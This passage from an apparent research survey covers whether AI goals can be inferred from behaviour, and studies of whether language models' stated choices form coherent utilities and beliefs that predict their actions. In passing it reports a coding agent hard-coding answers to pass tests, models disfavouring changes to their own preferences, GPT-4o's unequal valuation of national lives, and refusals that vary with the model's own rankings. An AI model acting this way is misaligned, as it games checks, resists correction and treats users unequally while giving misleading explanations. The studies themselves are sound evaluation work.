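The natural response is to prefer the simplest account that fits. The perverse chocolate-hater does seem more complicated than a man with a weakness for sweets. But they also proved that a preference for simplicity doesn't solve the problem, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states the account. The argument goes like this:

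1. Any account that fits the behaviour also lets us calculate it, by running the planner on the reward function. So a program for the behaviour needs to be at most slightly longer than the simplest account.
2. A few more instructions turn a program for the behaviour into a trivial account. For example, we can say that the system wants nothing and its planner just produces this behaviour, or that it plans perfectly and wants only to behave in exactly this way.
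3. So these trivial accounts are never more than a fixed number of instructions longer than the simplest account, however complicated the behaviour is.

A system that maximises a reward can also be described as minimising the negative of that reward, and the second description needs only a few extra program instructions. Simplicity might still favour the true description by a small margin, but that margin depends on the programming language and doesn't grow as we learn more. The proof holds even if we know what the system would do in every possible situation.

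At that point, all the accounts make the same predictions about the system as it is, but different predictions about what would happen if someone changed it. Suppose we could make the allergic man better at acting on his wants. If he really prefers the chocolate, he will keep eating it, but if he was making a mistake, he will stop. Forecasts about AI often have this form, because people want to know what a more capable successor would do with the goals a current model seems to have. A forecaster who treats a model's mistakes as part of its goals will expect the successor to keep making them.

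### Which assumptions restore an answer

People regularly infer each other's goals, so they must rely on more than behaviour. The theorems show that this extra knowledge must limit the possible goals, beliefs and planners.

The simplest approach is to assume a particular planner. If we know a triangle's beliefs and assume that it takes the best step apart from random slips, we can infer that it wants the red balloon when it heads straight for it. Methods for learning a reward function from demonstrations usually take the environment as known and make a similar assumption about the planner. Assuming that errors are random works badly when mistakes are systematic. An observer who made this assumption would conclude that the allergic man doesn't much mind hives. Assuming accurate beliefs is similarly risky, as Levine's delivery drone with the faulty map shows.

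We can sometimes measure the planner instead. Everitt and colleagues did something like this when they tested how accurately a model could estimate a block's height before asking it to build anything. If we know which errors a system makes when its goal is clear, we can recognise the same errors elsewhere, though we still have to assume it was trying during the first test.

Changing the system's surroundings also helps, but only in combination with other assumptions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a real goal should still predict behaviour after such a change, while an accidental one may not. Moving the coin in CoinRun, for example, couldn't rule out that the agent wanted the coin but had become very bad at finding it. We reject this because the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, and because it would be odd for a system to lose just one ability when nothing about it had changed.

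Evidence from inside the system can rule out many more accounts. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposes a strict test for an observer who knows exactly how a system's internal states change. The observer assigns a belief to each internal state. Whenever the system receives an input, the belief assigned to its new state must be the one Bayes' rule gives, and its action must be the best one according to that belief and a fixed goal. The beliefs may be false as long as they change consistently. This rules out an account in which the beliefs change arbitrarily to fit each new action. But several interpretations of the same system can still pass, and real systems, which update their beliefs only approximately, would fail.

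Dennett appealed to natural selection to explain why living things mostly have the beliefs and desires they ought to have. Training could play a similar part for an AI system. If developers rewarded a coding agent for making programs work, it is reasonable to start by assuming that the agent wants the programs to work. Such an assumption is weakest where training rewarded two goals equally, as in CoinRun.

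Suppose a coding agent makes a test pass by hard-coding the expected answer. An observer who assumes the agent understood the request will conclude that it cares more about passing tests than about writing working programs, while one who thinks it misunderstood will see a failed attempt to help. If the agent wrote a working program when the task was repeated with clearer instructions, a misunderstanding would be the more natural explanation. But an agent that wanted only to pass the test might also write a working program if the new instructions made it expect a stricter test.

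## Whether language models' stated choices fit one utility function

Researchers who study language models have narrowed the range of possible goals by fixing a list of outcomes in advance. They fit a utility function to a model's choices between some pairs of outcomes, then check whether it predicts the model's choices between other pairs. This measures choice consistency, or how well a system's choices across questions and wordings fit one ranking of outcomes. Recent models do well on the basic test but worse when researchers slightly improve one of the options or let the model decline to choose.

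### Fitting utilities to forced choices

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as the model receiving a kayak, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, global poverty falling by 10%, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They tested 18 open and five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave each model pairs of outcomes labelled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and used both orders of the outcomes.

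A model doesn't always give the same answer, so the result for each pair is a percentage. To turn these percentages into utilities, the researchers used a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The probability that x is preferred to y is one half when their average utilities are equal, and it approaches 1 as x's average rises further above y's. Suppose x has an average utility of 1.0, y has 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18. The difference in averages is 0.6, and the square root of the summed variances, 0.36, is 0.6. The probability is therefore Φ(0.6/0.6) = Φ(1), or about 0.84.

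The fit also predicts choices between pairs the model was never asked about. If a third outcome z has an average of −0.2 and the same variance, the model should choose y over z 84% of the time and x over z about 98% of the time. An agent with no overall ranking could easily violate the second prediction.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them, concentrating on pairs with similar fitted utilities and outcomes they had asked about least. They then tested the fitted utilities on pairs they hadn't used for fitting. Larger models had more decisive preferences, and a utility function predicted their choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose by tossing a coin.

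*Utility Engineering* mostly covers models from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. Each question was asked in a separate conversation, so each model's default character seems to rank outcomes consistently across conversations, at least when it has to pick one of two options.

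### Lotteries, internal activity and free-form answers

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, at their expected utility. Larger models came closer to doing so, including when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of its utilities for the individual candidates.

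Larger models also valued some outcomes as means to others. Their utility for an intermediate step roughly matched its chance of leading to a good result. The match was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic odds, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

The researchers trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to look for these utilities inside the models. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted to the answers did. So when these models process descriptions of outcomes, their internal activity contains the information needed to rank those outcomes. This doesn't show that the models have an internal objective, because a probe can detect information that a network never uses to choose, such as the critic's estimates in CoinRun.

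In another test, models answered questions in their own words, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is well above chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but predictions based on the fitted utilities would still be wrong more than a third of the time. The models only had to name a painting, so the result doesn't show whether fitted utilities affect what they do in other tasks.

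Larger models' rankings were more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. Larger models were also more opposed to gaining power by force, and gave lower utility to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. The second result resembles Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will try to preserve their goals, although the researchers note that it doesn't show models resisting such changes. The rankings were also easy to change. Further training of Llama 3.1 8B on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%.

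### Exchange rates between lives

The result that drew most attention to moral bias concerned trade-offs between lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's utility for different numbers of lives and fitted a curve:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Two quantities count as equal in value when their curves give the same utility. On this measure, about ten American lives were equal to one Japanese life in GPT-4o's utilities. Chinese lives also ranked above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, and GPT-4o's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American. The researchers noted that asking the same model directly may produce a denial that it prefers one country's people to another's.

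The size of these rates is less certain than their direction, because the calculation magnifies small differences in utility. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power (b₂ − b₁)/a. An exponent of about 2.3 gives a rate of ten to one. If better measurement halved the gap between the curves, that rate would fall to about three to one, and if it doubled the gap, the rate would rise to a hundred to one.

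### Better versions of the same option

A utility function that fits a model's choices among a fixed list of outcomes may not predict its choices when one of those outcomes is improved. If a model prefers a generator to some other prize, it should also prefer an excellent generator to that prize. To test this, Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from the list in *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, giving a ladder of seven steps. After people and GPT-5.5 checked the ladders, the team kept 100.

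They then compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 statements, asking about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates. The curve passes if it never falls, meaning each better version wins at least as often as the one below it. There were 3,000 curves for each model.

| Model | Curves that passed without reasoning | Curves that passed with reasoning |
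|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The pass rate ranged across models from 10.1% for a base model to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. It didn't rise steadily with model size. The mid-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest one in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60.0% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate large ones may make the small ones more consistent. Reasoning raised the pass rates of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered that of GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

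When the models chose directly between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 91% to 99% of the time. The inconsistency appeared only when they compared each step with something else.

A curve fails the test if its win rate drops even from 10 out of 20 to 9 out of 20, but a flat curve passes, so a model that ignored the improvements altogether would get a perfect score. A flat curve can be sensible, since even an excellent generator should lose to saving a child's life. But Opus 4.6 with reasoning, which had the highest pass rate, also had the smallest share of curves with a statistically detectable rise (58.0%), so part of its lead comes from curves that barely move.

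Some of the ladders may also be flawed. When GPT-5.5 checked whether each step changed only the intended property, 9 of the 146 draft ladders clearly passed and 22 clearly failed. The researchers kept each of the other 115 unless it failed a different check.

### Why few cycles and many ladder failures can both occur

GPT-5.4 failed 41% of its curves even with reasoning, while the largest models in *Utility Engineering* had cycles in fewer than 1% of triples. The studies tested different models, but the same model could produce both results.

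A curve can fall without the model's preferences forming a cycle. Suppose the model chooses a generator over a kayak in 18 of 20 trials, and a better generator over the kayak in 17. The curve has fallen, but the model still prefers both generators to the kayak. If the figures were 11 and 9, the preferences would form a cycle: the model would prefer the better generator to the ordinary one, the ordinary one to the kayak, and the kayak to the better generator.

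Cycles are also rare among outcomes that differ a lot in value. In the Thurstonian example, x, y and z have average utilities 0.6 apart. If we draw one answer for each pair, the three answers form a cycle about 4% of the time. Doubling the gaps reduces this to about 0.05%. Three outcomes picked at random from a list that includes kayaks and asteroid impacts will usually be far apart in value, whereas neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together by design.

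Finally, each curve has six steps up, and it fails if any of them lowers the win rate. If each step independently had a 91.5% chance of not lowering it, about 59% of curves would pass (0.915⁶). GPT-5.4's pass rate with reasoning was close to this, so a fairly low error rate at each step is enough to explain its result.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that a version's position on its ladder helped predict choices they had held back for 95.1% of the ladders, counting each model separately. They nevertheless conclude that current models have regularities inherited from their training data rather than coherent values, partly because failures were concentrated in certain subjects. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of curves about life and species but only 38% of those about personal freedom, though there were only four ladders on the first subject and three on the second. A simpler reading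 of the main results is that a utility function roughly predicts these models' choices but becomes unreliable when the options are close in value.

### Dollar judgements about a user's preferences

Ranking options requires less consistency than pricing them. Some software prompts a language model to estimate how much a user would pay for various things, fits a utility function to the answers, and then chooses for the user. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such answers are consistent with one another. The answers are the model's estimates of someone else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about its own.

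The researchers gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a short description of a user's preferences. They then asked the models for the most the user would pay for a given flight, apartment or hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the user to be indifferent between it and another.

Suppose a model answers that a user would pay up to $500 for one hotel room, which costs $450, and up to $560 for another, which costs $480. The first room is then worth $50 more than its price to the user, and the second is worth $80 more. If asked how much the second room's price would have to change to make the two rooms equally attractive, the model should therefore answer that it would have to rise by $30. If it answers that the price would have to fall by $20, it has contradicted itself about which room the user should book.

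The researchers asked each model every question 15 times to separate lasting disagreements from random variation. They divided the questions into nine groups, each with one kind of item and one description of the user, and chose the item values that best fit the answers. For five of the models, no set of values could account for the answers in any of the groups. For Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true of four groups. The errors that remained with the best-fitting values were typically 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. For Opus 4.8, the error was about $38 on a month's rent and $109 on a hotel room.

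In 2.1% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, its answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers. So the way a developer phrases the question can determine what the software books. Ford and colleagues didn't run the test on people, who are also inconsistent about what they would pay, so the models may be no less consistent than the users they act for.

### Wording, roles and answer length

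Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, rephrased the instructions, changed the option labels "A" and "B", and placed questions after long, unrelated software code. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed.

In all these variations, the model still had to pick one of two options. Changing that format has larger effects. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often moved the results by more than the typical difference between countries.

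They also had models rate pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences shifted when they had to give reasons first, and when the prompt cast them as a career coach or job applicant instead of a hiring manager. Preferences could reasonably vary by role if each role brings out a somewhat different character, but then a utility function fitted in one role may not describe the model's choices in another.

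*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) reports that models' choices express different values when a moral dilemma has four courses of action instead of two. People's choices also shift, but models giving advice move away from valuing freedom more sharply than people do.

In real use, most answers are longer than the single letter of a multiple-choice response. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values implied by models' short decisions in everyday dilemmas with those implied by longer answers, where models had to give 5, 10 or 20 arguments with the most important first. The two correlated only weakly. Answers with 5 arguments also matched those with 10 or 20 poorly. Part of the mismatch may come from how the values were measured, since choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks. All the models had fewer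 than ten billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent.

### When a model may decline to choose

Khan and colleagues also retested the finding about lives in different countries by asking GPT-4o to rate its preference between pairs of the 11 countries that Mazeika and colleagues used. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose the middle option for every pair on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle.

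One explanation is that GPT-4o has no real preference between the countries and falls back on a habit to break the tie when forced to choose. Another is that it does have a bias, but its training taught it to give the approved answer when one is available. The retest's results fit both explanations. The retest also used average ratings instead of fitted curves, so it didn't measure the ten-to-one rate. If the habit only breaks ties, GPT-4o should abandon it when one option saves more people. A further test could offer it one Japanese life or five American lives, with and without a neutral option. If it still chose the single life when forced, the habit would be more than a tie-breaker.

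Models often give neutral answers to abstract questions. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they put first. When "Equal Preference" and "Depends" were available, models gave one of those answers in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons. "Depends" is often a sensible answer, because truthfulness may matter more in one situation and privacy in another. A model that gives this answer may still have a preference in a specific case.

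The neutral answers did help to identify which preferences were worth measuring. When Mahajan and colleagues excluded comparisons that a model had called neutral, its ranking of values matched its forced choices in detailed dilemmas more closely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. Forced answers to the neutral comparisons had apparently added mostly noise.

Models don't always take a neutral option, however. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), they could give a kidney to one of two patients or flip a coin. They rarely flipped the coin, and did so much less often than people. In the medical cases in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), the patients differed only in how far they were to blame for their condition, and models chose to "decide randomly" in 79.3% of trials. This fell to 59.1% when the researchers relabelled the option "decline to choose". How often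 a model appears to have no preference therefore depends on the case and on the name of the neutral option.

### What averaging over option order hides

A model can avoid expressing a preference in a forced choice by always answering "A". When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" indicates indifference. They average over the two orders, which turns the "always A" answers into a 50% preference for each option.

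Without some correction of this kind, "always A" would count as a strong preference for whichever option came first, and no utility function could predict that. The swap works whether the model favours the first position or the letter "A", because each outcome gets both half the time. *GYROval* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about which of the two models favour. Mazeika and colleagues found that averaging made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices, and they take this as strong evidence of indifference. But we'd expect the same improvement if the model had a weak preference and a strong habit of choosing "A".

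*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports experiments in which models chose between texts written by people and by models. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 83% of the time when it made the same choice regardless of which text came first. Over all trials, it chose them only 63% of the time, because the order of the texts determined its choice in 72% of these comparisons.

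*DIAL* (2026) estimates the habit separately instead of averaging it away. It gives each option a score s and each model an order effect b:

P(choose x when x comes first) = σ(sₓ − sᵧ + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If x scores 1 point higher than y and the order effect b is 4, the model chooses x 99% of the time when x comes first and 5% of the time when it comes second. The average is 52%, which looks like indifference. Setting b to zero gives σ(1), or 73%, so the model prefers x. With only ten trials in each order, it would be hard to tell this model from one with no preference.

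The model may also have no ranking of the two options, like Thornley's agent with the egg and the album. If GPT-4o is instead exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should take $3,500 over the car in both orders. If it answers "A" in both orders at both $2,500 and $3,500, it can't be indifferent in both cases, because it would rather have $3,500 than $2,500. It would then have either a gap in its preferences or a preference too weak to overcome its habit of answering "A". The published example includes no amounts between $1,000 and $3,000 or between $3,000 and $10,000, so it is compatible with all three explanations.

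## Whether attributed beliefs and preferences predict what language models do

A utility function fitted to some of a language model's choices between outcomes predicts most of its other choices between outcomes. The intentional stance requires more than that, because when we attribute a desire to a system, we expect it to do whatever it believes will satisfy the desire, including things that look nothing like the choices we started from. Suppose a colleague always ticks "giant pandas" on questionnaires about good causes. Saying that she cares about pandas is helpful if she also does other things for them, such as giving money to protect them. Otherwise, the desire only restates her answers, much as the lectern's desire to stay put restates the fact that it doesn't move.

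Several groups ran tests of this kind on language models in 2026. The preferences that models showed when asked to choose between outcomes predicted the advice they gave, but had little or no effect on how well the models worked. Beliefs were better predictors, since one estimated degree of belief predicted a model's answers to many different questions about the same case.

### Better work for a preferred cause

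In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. After fitting the rankings that predicted about 94% of held-out choices, they asked the same seven models to enter writing competitions with persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as a project to save 60 giant pandas, if its entry won.

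For each comparison, a model did the same task twice. One prompt promised an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other promised one from the bottom third. Three other language models then compared the two results without seeing the promises, and could declare a tie. The 8,400 pairs covered seven models, four tasks and four kinds of outcome (religions, animals, countries and policies), with 75 comparisons for each combination.

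The judges picked a winner in only 3,865 of the comparisons. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

This would mean little if the models couldn't write any better or the judges couldn't tell. Zhou and Ackerman therefore used the same tasks and judges to compare other pairs of prompts:

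| First prompt | Second prompt | Decided pairs won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a preferred outcome | Promises a dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Asks for maximum effort | Doesn't mention effort | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls the model "skilled" at it | 61.2% |
| Promises to fund a harmful cause | Mentions no sponsor or cause | 40.5% |

The request for effort, which included the sentence "Do not produce a default or merely adequate essay," made essays about 17 words longer and incident reports about 66 words longer, and the models used more unusual words. The prompts with and without the request both promised to fund healthcare at a children's hospital. Entries written for a model's preferred outcomes did no better than the hospital entries written without the request, winning 48.6% of the time. So the models weren't already writing as well as they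 could.

The harmful causes included research into biological weapons that target ethnic groups. Some models refused to write for these causes, but the researchers excluded refusals, so the drop in quality comes from entries the models wrote. The drop was largest for grant abstracts, where abstracts for harmful causes won only 29.9% of decided pairs.

A wider gap between the two outcomes in the model's ranking didn't generally make the preferred side more likely to win. The tenth of pairs with the widest gaps was a partial exception, with the preferred side winning 57.3% of the time. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, Ackerman reports that this exception came entirely from the policy outcomes. The model seemed to do worse work for policies it disliked, since its work for policies it liked was no better than its work when the prompt promised nothing.

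### Whether a promised reward is a fair test

A desire gives an agent a reason to act only if the agent believes that acting will help. A model that wanted to save pandas would have no reason to write a better essay if it thought the competition was made up. One commenter on Ackerman's post thought the models could probably tell that the competition wasn't real. Ackerman replied that the harmful causes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the models' work, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion when they reasoned in writing.

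The harmful causes don't settle whether the models took the competition at face value, since a model could have learned to hold back at any mention of biological weapons, even if it doesn't think anyone will build them. The models' written reasoning is better evidence that they did. The promised outcomes still made no difference when the models could reason before writing their essays.

A model might also care about pandas but care more about serving every user equally well. An employee with a favourite charity doesn't usually write worse reports when another charity will benefit. Such a priority could explain why the models didn't neglect the outcomes they ranked low. It doesn't explain why they left room for improvement when up to 1,000 lives were supposedly at stake, but they may not have known that they could do better. The request for effort could have worked by indicating what kind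 of text the user wanted, which the promise of a reward didn't do.

Nobody has run the same experiment on people, so we don't know how much a promised donation would improve a person's essay, and the models might be less unusual than they appear.

Standard mathematics and coding tests are of little use for checking whether attributed preferences predict what models do. On one coding test, models passed 57.7% of the time for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a dispreferred one and 57.3% with no incentive. But asking models to try harder didn't raise scores on such tests either, so these tests might not detect even a strong motive.

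The result rules out a large effect of these preferences on these writing tasks. Knowing a model's full ranking of outcomes would have barely helped someone guess which of its two essays was better. The result doesn't rule out preferences that affect other kinds of behaviour.

### Advice and refusals

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five models from two unnamed companies ranked 72 possible recipients of donations by preference. They then asked each model, in separate conversations, which of two recipients a user should give money to. The order in which the models recommended recipients closely matched the order in which they preferred them, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the models had to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

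This is only a small step beyond the original choices, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I support?" are similar questions. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

Refusals are more revealing, since nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. The researchers repeated each request until the model answered, and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when they ranked the recipients low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also explained their refusals differently depending on the recipient, saying that donating was a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals for the most-preferred quarter of recipients, but in only 51% to 61% for the least-preferred quarter. A user who received one refusal couldn't tell that the model's ranking had made it more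 likely.

The effects mostly disappeared when Slama and colleagues measured performance. They gave the models 9,427 yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most-preferred. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required web searches, programming or breaking into computer systems, although they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

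They suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences whenever a user needs a task done well. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations learned from text, which produce consistent answers but have little effect on other behaviour. If helpfulness training is responsible, the preferences should affect behaviour more in models with less of that training, or in situations where it isn't clear what would help the user. Nobody has yet reported that comparison.

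### Choices in games and choices between tasks

A preference might affect what a model chooses as well as how hard it works. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models 15 tests of the kind economists use to measure generosity, dislike of inequality and concern for the environment. The models then played three games, each with a partner that followed a fixed rule. In one game, each player received ten tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pot. Contributing raised the players' combined earnings but lowered the contributor's own.

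The researchers fitted a utility function with weights on the model's own money, its partner's money, the gap between them, and environmental benefits. They allowed for errors such as short-sightedness, repeating the last move, and choosing at random. The models gave their own money and their partner's about equal weight in the tests, but gave their partner's money almost no weight in all three games. Predictions based on the tests therefore underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves. This happened even in the last round, when a failure to plan ahead couldn't explain it.

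Preferences inferred from one game were more useful for predicting another. Abels and colleagues prompted the models to play characters with particular priorities, such as caring only about the environment. They then inferred a model's preferences from its moves in one game and used them to predict its moves in a different one. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the model would follow the prompt's priorities perfectly. But both games used the same character description, so some of the consistency must come from the instructions. Both games also described outcomes in terms of money and environmental benefit.

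Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found that what language models wrote about freely predicted which tasks they later chose. They let 20 models write about anything they liked, and most of the essays were contemplative pieces on subjects such as memory and silence. A language model then wrote questions that would call for similar answers. When the models had to pick one of two questions and answer it, nearly all of them preferred these questions to every type of question that people had asked on Quora. Part of the effect could come from style, though, because a language model wrote the contemplative questions and the models also preferred well-written questions.

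### One degree of belief and sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested beliefs instead of preferences. They asked whether a single number for each case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to many different questions. They used 500 cases from each of three subjects:

- Medicine: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease.
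- Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf: whether a particular player is one.
- Social science: which of two versions of a survey experiment produced the higher average result.

Nine models each received 16 prompts about each case. Three prompts asked how likely something was, as a number, on a verbal scale or as a range. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve specified what was at stake, using a probability threshold, a bet, or a statement of how bad one kind of mistake was compared with another.

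Suppose a model thinks there is a 25% chance that a patient has kidney disease. It should accept a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise, because the expected gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points. If the bet wins only two points, the model should decline, because the expected gain is 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 points. In general, a bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1), which is 20% when r is four. The same 25% estimate should determine all twelve decisions, so the model should also screen the patient if told to screen anyone with at least a 20% risk, or if told that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person.

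Real answers are noisier than this, so Smolin and Wilder predicted the probability of each answer. If z is the degree of belief, the formula for a yes-or-no question j is:

logit P(yes to question j) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

Here logit(p) means ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns a probability into a number that can take any value. Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same for every patient, so only z varies between patients. The researchers also required β to be positive, so a stronger belief can never make "yes" less likely. Without restrictions like these, the test would be uninformative, because a single number could encode any pattern of answers, much as some utility function fits any behaviour.

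The researchers estimated z for new cases from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order when the model answered them differently. Guessing would score 0.5. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in answers (R²). Less capable models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general ability.

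One number also seems to be enough. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing more flexible curves, didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

### Unfamiliar wordings and subjects

In those tests, the researchers had already seen how the model answered the same questions about other cases. They next tried to predict its answers to kinds of prompts they hadn't used for fitting. For this they used a formula with the same α and β for every wording:

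logit P(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

The threshold τ is the probability above which the stated payoffs favour "yes". Suppose α is zero, the model's degree of belief is 40% and the threshold is 20%. The model then answers "yes" 73% of the time if β is 1, and 98% of the time if β is 4. A larger β means the model acts more reliably on its belief. The more capable models came closer to switching sharply from "no" to "yes" at a threshold.

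Smolin and Wilder fitted this formula to two of the three ways of stating the payoffs and tested it on the third. They did the same with the three subject areas, and then combined both tests. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. A formula fitted only to Werewolf and survey experiments could therefore predict such a model's medical decisions quite well, given some of the model's other answers about the same patient. Predictions for weaker models lost much more accuracy.

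Just asking the best models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full method, so a forecaster doesn't need all those other answers if the model is strong.

Wording still affected the weaker models. For example, they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. Their answers followed z, so attributing a belief to them is still useful, but a forecaster would have to learn how each wording shifts their decisions. The strongest model used thresholds close to those the prompts implied.

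Models don't always adopt the payoffs in their instructions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a disease and, separately, for a diagnosis. They then inferred the penalties for missed cases, false alarms and deferred decisions that best explained the diagnoses. The models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, were fairly consistent, but all of them struggled to describe the penalties that explained their decisions and to follow different ones when told to. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in Smolin and Wilder's study, is newer, which may be why it followed instructions more closely.

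### Whether the belief belongs to the model or the conversation

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a belief attributed in one conversation carries over to others, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about the same case five separate times and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning.

Answers that followed the same reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning affected the belief. Differences in the preceding reasoning typically explained about half of the variation in a model's answers about a given case.

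The researchers then asked all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers given after another, but answers given after the same piece were usually better predictors, sometimes by a wide margin. The model's weights therefore give a rough idea of what it will believe about a case, and the conversation so far gives a better one. Someone who surveys a model in fresh conversations could be wrong about what an agent believes after hours of work on a task.

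### Comparing beliefs with preferences

The experiments tested beliefs and preferences differently, so they don't show that language models have beliefs but no desires. Smolin and Wilder's prompts were all about the same unknown fact, and most included instructions for turning the model's estimate into a decision. The writing prompts never included instructions to let a model's ranking of outcomes affect its work. Preferences also predicted very well when a question required the ranking, as in the held-out choices and the donation advice, but they predicted little when a model would have had to apply them without being asked.

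Attributed beliefs haven't yet been tested that way. Suppose an agent comes across a patient while tidying a clinic's appointment list, and when asked in a separate conversation, it puts that patient's chance of kidney disease at 60%. If the agent books a test or alerts a doctor on its own initiative, the attributed belief has predicted something new. If it carries on tidying, beliefs may have the same gap between answers and actions as preferences. Smolin and Wilder studied only single decisions and list other kinds of task as future work.

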